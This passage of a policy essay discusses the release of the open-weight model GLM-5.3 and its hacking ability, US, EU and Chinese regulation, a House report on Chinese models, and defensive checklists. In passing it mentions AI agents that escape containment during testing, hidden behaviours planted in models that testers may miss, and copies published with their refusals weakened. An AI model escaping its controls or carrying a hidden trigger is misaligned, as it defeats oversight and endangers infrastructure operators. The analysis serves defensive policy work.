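There is no known list of the weaknesses that Z.ai found or repaired in those two weeks. The hacking scores in the model card after the weights came out, which the German site KIberblick lists in *GLM-5.3*, match those in the announcement. Either Z.ai didn't repeat the tests after hardening the model, or the hardening didn't change its hacking ability. Irregular's tests of the downloaded model fit the second explanation.

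Even a longer delay would not have stopped other developers from publishing copies with weakened refusals. The two-week delay also gave defenders little time. Z.ai and Chinese security teams had counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) points out that these are Z.ai's own figures and have not been independently certified. At the announcement, 53 findings, about 2 percent, were public, and thousands remained under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. Two weeks later, anyone with enough computing power could start using the same model to look for the rest.

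If the number of unpatched systems halves every three months, as in the earlier worked example, a two-week delay gives time to patch about 10 percent of them. For industrial equipment, where the number halves every 24 months, it gives time to patch about 1 percent. A three-month delay would have given time to patch half of the ordinary systems, but only if Z.ai had used it to get patches written and installed.

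Z.ai added one control that can still work after release. The licence requires some companies with revenue above a threshold to pass a Z.ai security review if they host the model for others. A criminal can ignore the licence, but a large hosting company has good reason to obey it, and many users need a host because even a compressed GLM-5.3 takes up at least 217 GB. How much this helps depends on what the review requires.

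### The American review and its exemption for open models

No US federal law requires developers to have a model tested before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary programme in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order's 60-day deadline for working out the details passed on 1 August without an announcement, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

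On 4 August, officials described the review process to AI companies in a closed meeting at the White House. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would be exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking results would be reviewed, but that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't check the exemption or find out what counts as state of the art. Developers and officials may also disagree about what counts, according to Xinhua, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

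The likely motive was competition with China. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open source AI had a "tremendous role" and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a voluntary process for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that this doesn't justify exempting them from rules on reducing risk.

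The exemption is backwards for hacking risk, because testing before release matters most when the developer can't correct the model afterwards. The government can test open weights without anyone's permission once they are public, and it could not force Z.ai to submit a model. British and American testers could assess Kimi K3 early only because Moonshot offered it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. But American open-weight developers could take part in the same review as their closed competitors.

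As far as is publicly known, the exemption still stands in December, even though GLM-5.3 has made the kind of jump that was supposed to prompt a review. The main later change is the accord six companies signed with the White House on 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary, and that the executive order Trump signed the same day puts no obligations on private parties. It adds that such commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign.

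On 3 December 2026, US officials and the signatories of an AI accord set deadlines for the companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will keep its models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". A board committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. These measures respond to agents that escape during testing, and they are useful for developers of both open and closed models. Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights, are among the signatories, but the deadlines concern internal controls, not the decision to publish weights.

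The US government's own AI testers are in a weak position. CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI to include "superintelligence", gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the center's staff to report to it informally, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics fear this will put political pressure on the center's findings, while others hope it will bring more money and influence. In August, members of Congress asked why the center had suddenly stopped publishing some of its safety reports, which can't help a water company choose a model if they aren't public.

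The firmest American action of the year applied to closed models. The June order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control directive, and Anthropic switched the models off because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government could enforce the order only because Anthropic still controlled access to the models.

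### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is legally binding on any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training material.

The Act excuses open-source developers from the first two duties, but they must still meet the duties on copyright and training material. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and pass on the model, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. A licence like GLM-5.3's may not qualify, because it puts an extra condition on large hosting companies.

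A model loses this relief if it has what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning it could do serious harm across the EU market. The developer then has the full set of duties, whether the weights are open or closed, and must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate a model that took fewer as having systemic risk.

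The threshold is a poor guide to hacking ability. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training calculations at six times the weights in use multiplied by the tokens of training text. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion weights by Z.ai's count but uses only about 40 billion for each token. It would therefore reach the threshold after

10²⁵ / (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

A model built this way could train on an enormous amount of text and still fall below the threshold. Further training can also add skill that the threshold doesn't measure, as it did for GLM-5.3. For hacking, the Commission's power to designate models by their abilities therefore matters more than the threshold.

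Some of the Act's duties also fit open models badly. A developer can't report an incident involving a downloaded copy unless someone tells it, and protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until it publishes them. The duty to test before release can do the most good, because the developer can still decide to wait.

### China

China's State Council, its central government, has called for an open source AI ecosystem with "international influence". In a joint report that quotes this instruction, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee say state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing support the leading developers while they lose money. Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy of cheap exports that tie foreign users to Chinese technology. The committees want Americans to use fewer Chinese models, and an academy's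 analysis is weaker evidence of intent than an order would be, but the State Council clearly supports open release.

China's 2023 interim measures for AI services require security assessments and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Those rules mostly concern the content that services provide to the Chinese public, so they are a poor way to check whether published weights could help someone attack a foreign power company.

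The support may also have limits. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A utility that depends on Chinese models could keep its existing copies but might not get better models.

### The House report on Chinese models

The two committees published their report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They had received classified briefings and information from three American companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

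The committees have good evidence that Chinese models are popular. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August, 60 percent of the American traffic it handled, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run models on their own machines. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token when used through an API, though the committees did not calculate what self-hosting costs. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and has told the committees it will look into phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

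The committees compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks despite an official warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models may be harder to trace than equipment because a company can download one, adapt it and sell it under another name.

The committees' evidence on attacks comes mainly from the tests of GLM-5.3 by Anthropic and government scientists. They also cite break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese open source testing program with a DeepSeek model. This example is weaker than it appears because a closed American model may also have been involved, given CrowdStrike's finding about Claude, and the attacker may have used DeepSeek's hosted service instead of a downloaded model.

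The report has 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the main prohibitions:

- Federal agencies and contractors doing federal work should not use Chinese-developed models.
- Operators should remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Nobody should spend federal cybersecurity grants on them.

The ban in federal systems would extend an October order in which the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The committees also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing and lawful access to leading American models for training.

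Uren supports that programme but calls the report "a bit handwavy" about what could go wrong when a company uses a Chinese model. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss security problems, which he thinks is true of any AI system. DoorDash already takes precautions that would help against a faulty American model as well as a Chinese one. It treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposals as untrusted, checks that model files haven't changed, and allows only secure file formats.

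His objection is fair for a food delivery company. A utility has more to lose from a hidden behaviour that testers miss, and a rival government has a plausible motive to plant one. There is therefore a reasonable case for keeping Chinese models out of the systems that run pumps and switch power lines. The case for keeping them off an isolated machine that reads logs is weaker. "Sensitive functions" needs a definition that separates these uses, or operators could lose the kind of tool that Hugging Face relied on in July.

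By mid-November, the Trump administration had not gone as far as the committees. It was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The federal government had itself used an Alibaba model on a website for searching proposed regulations.

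### Country of origin and form of release

Many of the arguments about Chinese open-weight models are really about one of those two adjectives. A water company faces different problems with each combination:

| Model | Where the company's data goes | Who can cut off access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American, hosted | The developer or its cloud provider | The developer or the US government |
| American, downloaded | Wherever the company runs it | Nobody, for the existing copy |
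| Chinese, hosted by its developer | The Chinese developer | The developer or the Chinese government |
| Chinese, downloaded | Wherever the company runs it | Nobody, for the existing copy |

A downloaded model's country of origin matters for hidden behaviour and the supply of later versions, but it hardly affects how useful the model is to attackers. An American open-weight model as good as GLM-5.3 would be just as useful to someone attacking a power company, so the committees' proposed programme would have to test its models before release. The American open-weight models now available include Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron.

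### What a national ban can still do

By the time lawmakers react to a model, people in many countries may have copies. The US government can still keep the model out of federal systems and American utilities. It can also forbid American companies to host the model, which would make it less convenient for attackers who can't afford their own hardware. But an attacker abroad can run the model on their own machines or rent it from a host outside American jurisdiction.

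Khawam argues that after publication, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the most promising chokepoint, because a large model needs expensive chips as well as its weights. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted AI chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The rule could slow the training of the next model, but it does nothing about copies of GLM-5.3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls as ineffective and costly, but says companies that provide access to models are well placed to act against misuse. Hosting companies can look for misuse without a general ban, which is a good reason to start with them.

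A ban on American open-weight models would be worse than a ban on using Chinese ones. An article in Just Security argues that banning American models would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models without slowing China down. The security benefit would be small as long as Chinese developers publish models of similar ability, and American defenders would lose models they could inspect and run themselves. The case for a temporary restriction on a single release would be stronger if an American developer were about to publish a model far better than GLM-5.3 at hacking, because the delay could give defenders meaningful time to prepare.

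### Checklists

For a developer:

1. Contain the agents before testing how well they hack, and give someone the authority to stop the test when an alarm goes off.
2. Measure the model's hacking ability with its refusals removed and with some extra training, then compare it with the best models people can already download.
3. Pay outsiders to break the safeguards, and fix what they find.
4. Choose a form of release, and write down in advance which result would make you restrict it.
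5. Before publishing weights, report the flaws the model has found and wait for patches to the worst ones.
6. Publish what the tests found and what you changed.

For a regulator:

1. Base testing requirements on measured ability, and apply them to open and closed models before release.
2. Publish the criteria, and as many of the results as safety allows.
3. Give the testers enough money and independence to report unwelcome findings.
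4. Pay for patches, maintainers, and the removal of old controllers from the internet.
5. Judge a foreign model by where it runs and what it can reach, and limit bans to uses where a hidden fault could do physical harm.
6. Review the rules whenever a much better open-weight model appears.

For an infrastructure operator:

1. Take controllers off the internet, replace default passwords, and tighten the gateways between the office and the equipment.
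2. Patch the systems that outsiders can reach, and isolate those you can't patch.
3. Find out which models your staff and suppliers use, including models inside other products.
4. Apply for trusted access before you need it. If your staff can maintain an open-weight model, test one and keep it on an isolated machine.
5. Treat whatever a model reads or proposes as untrusted, and never let it send commands to the equipment.
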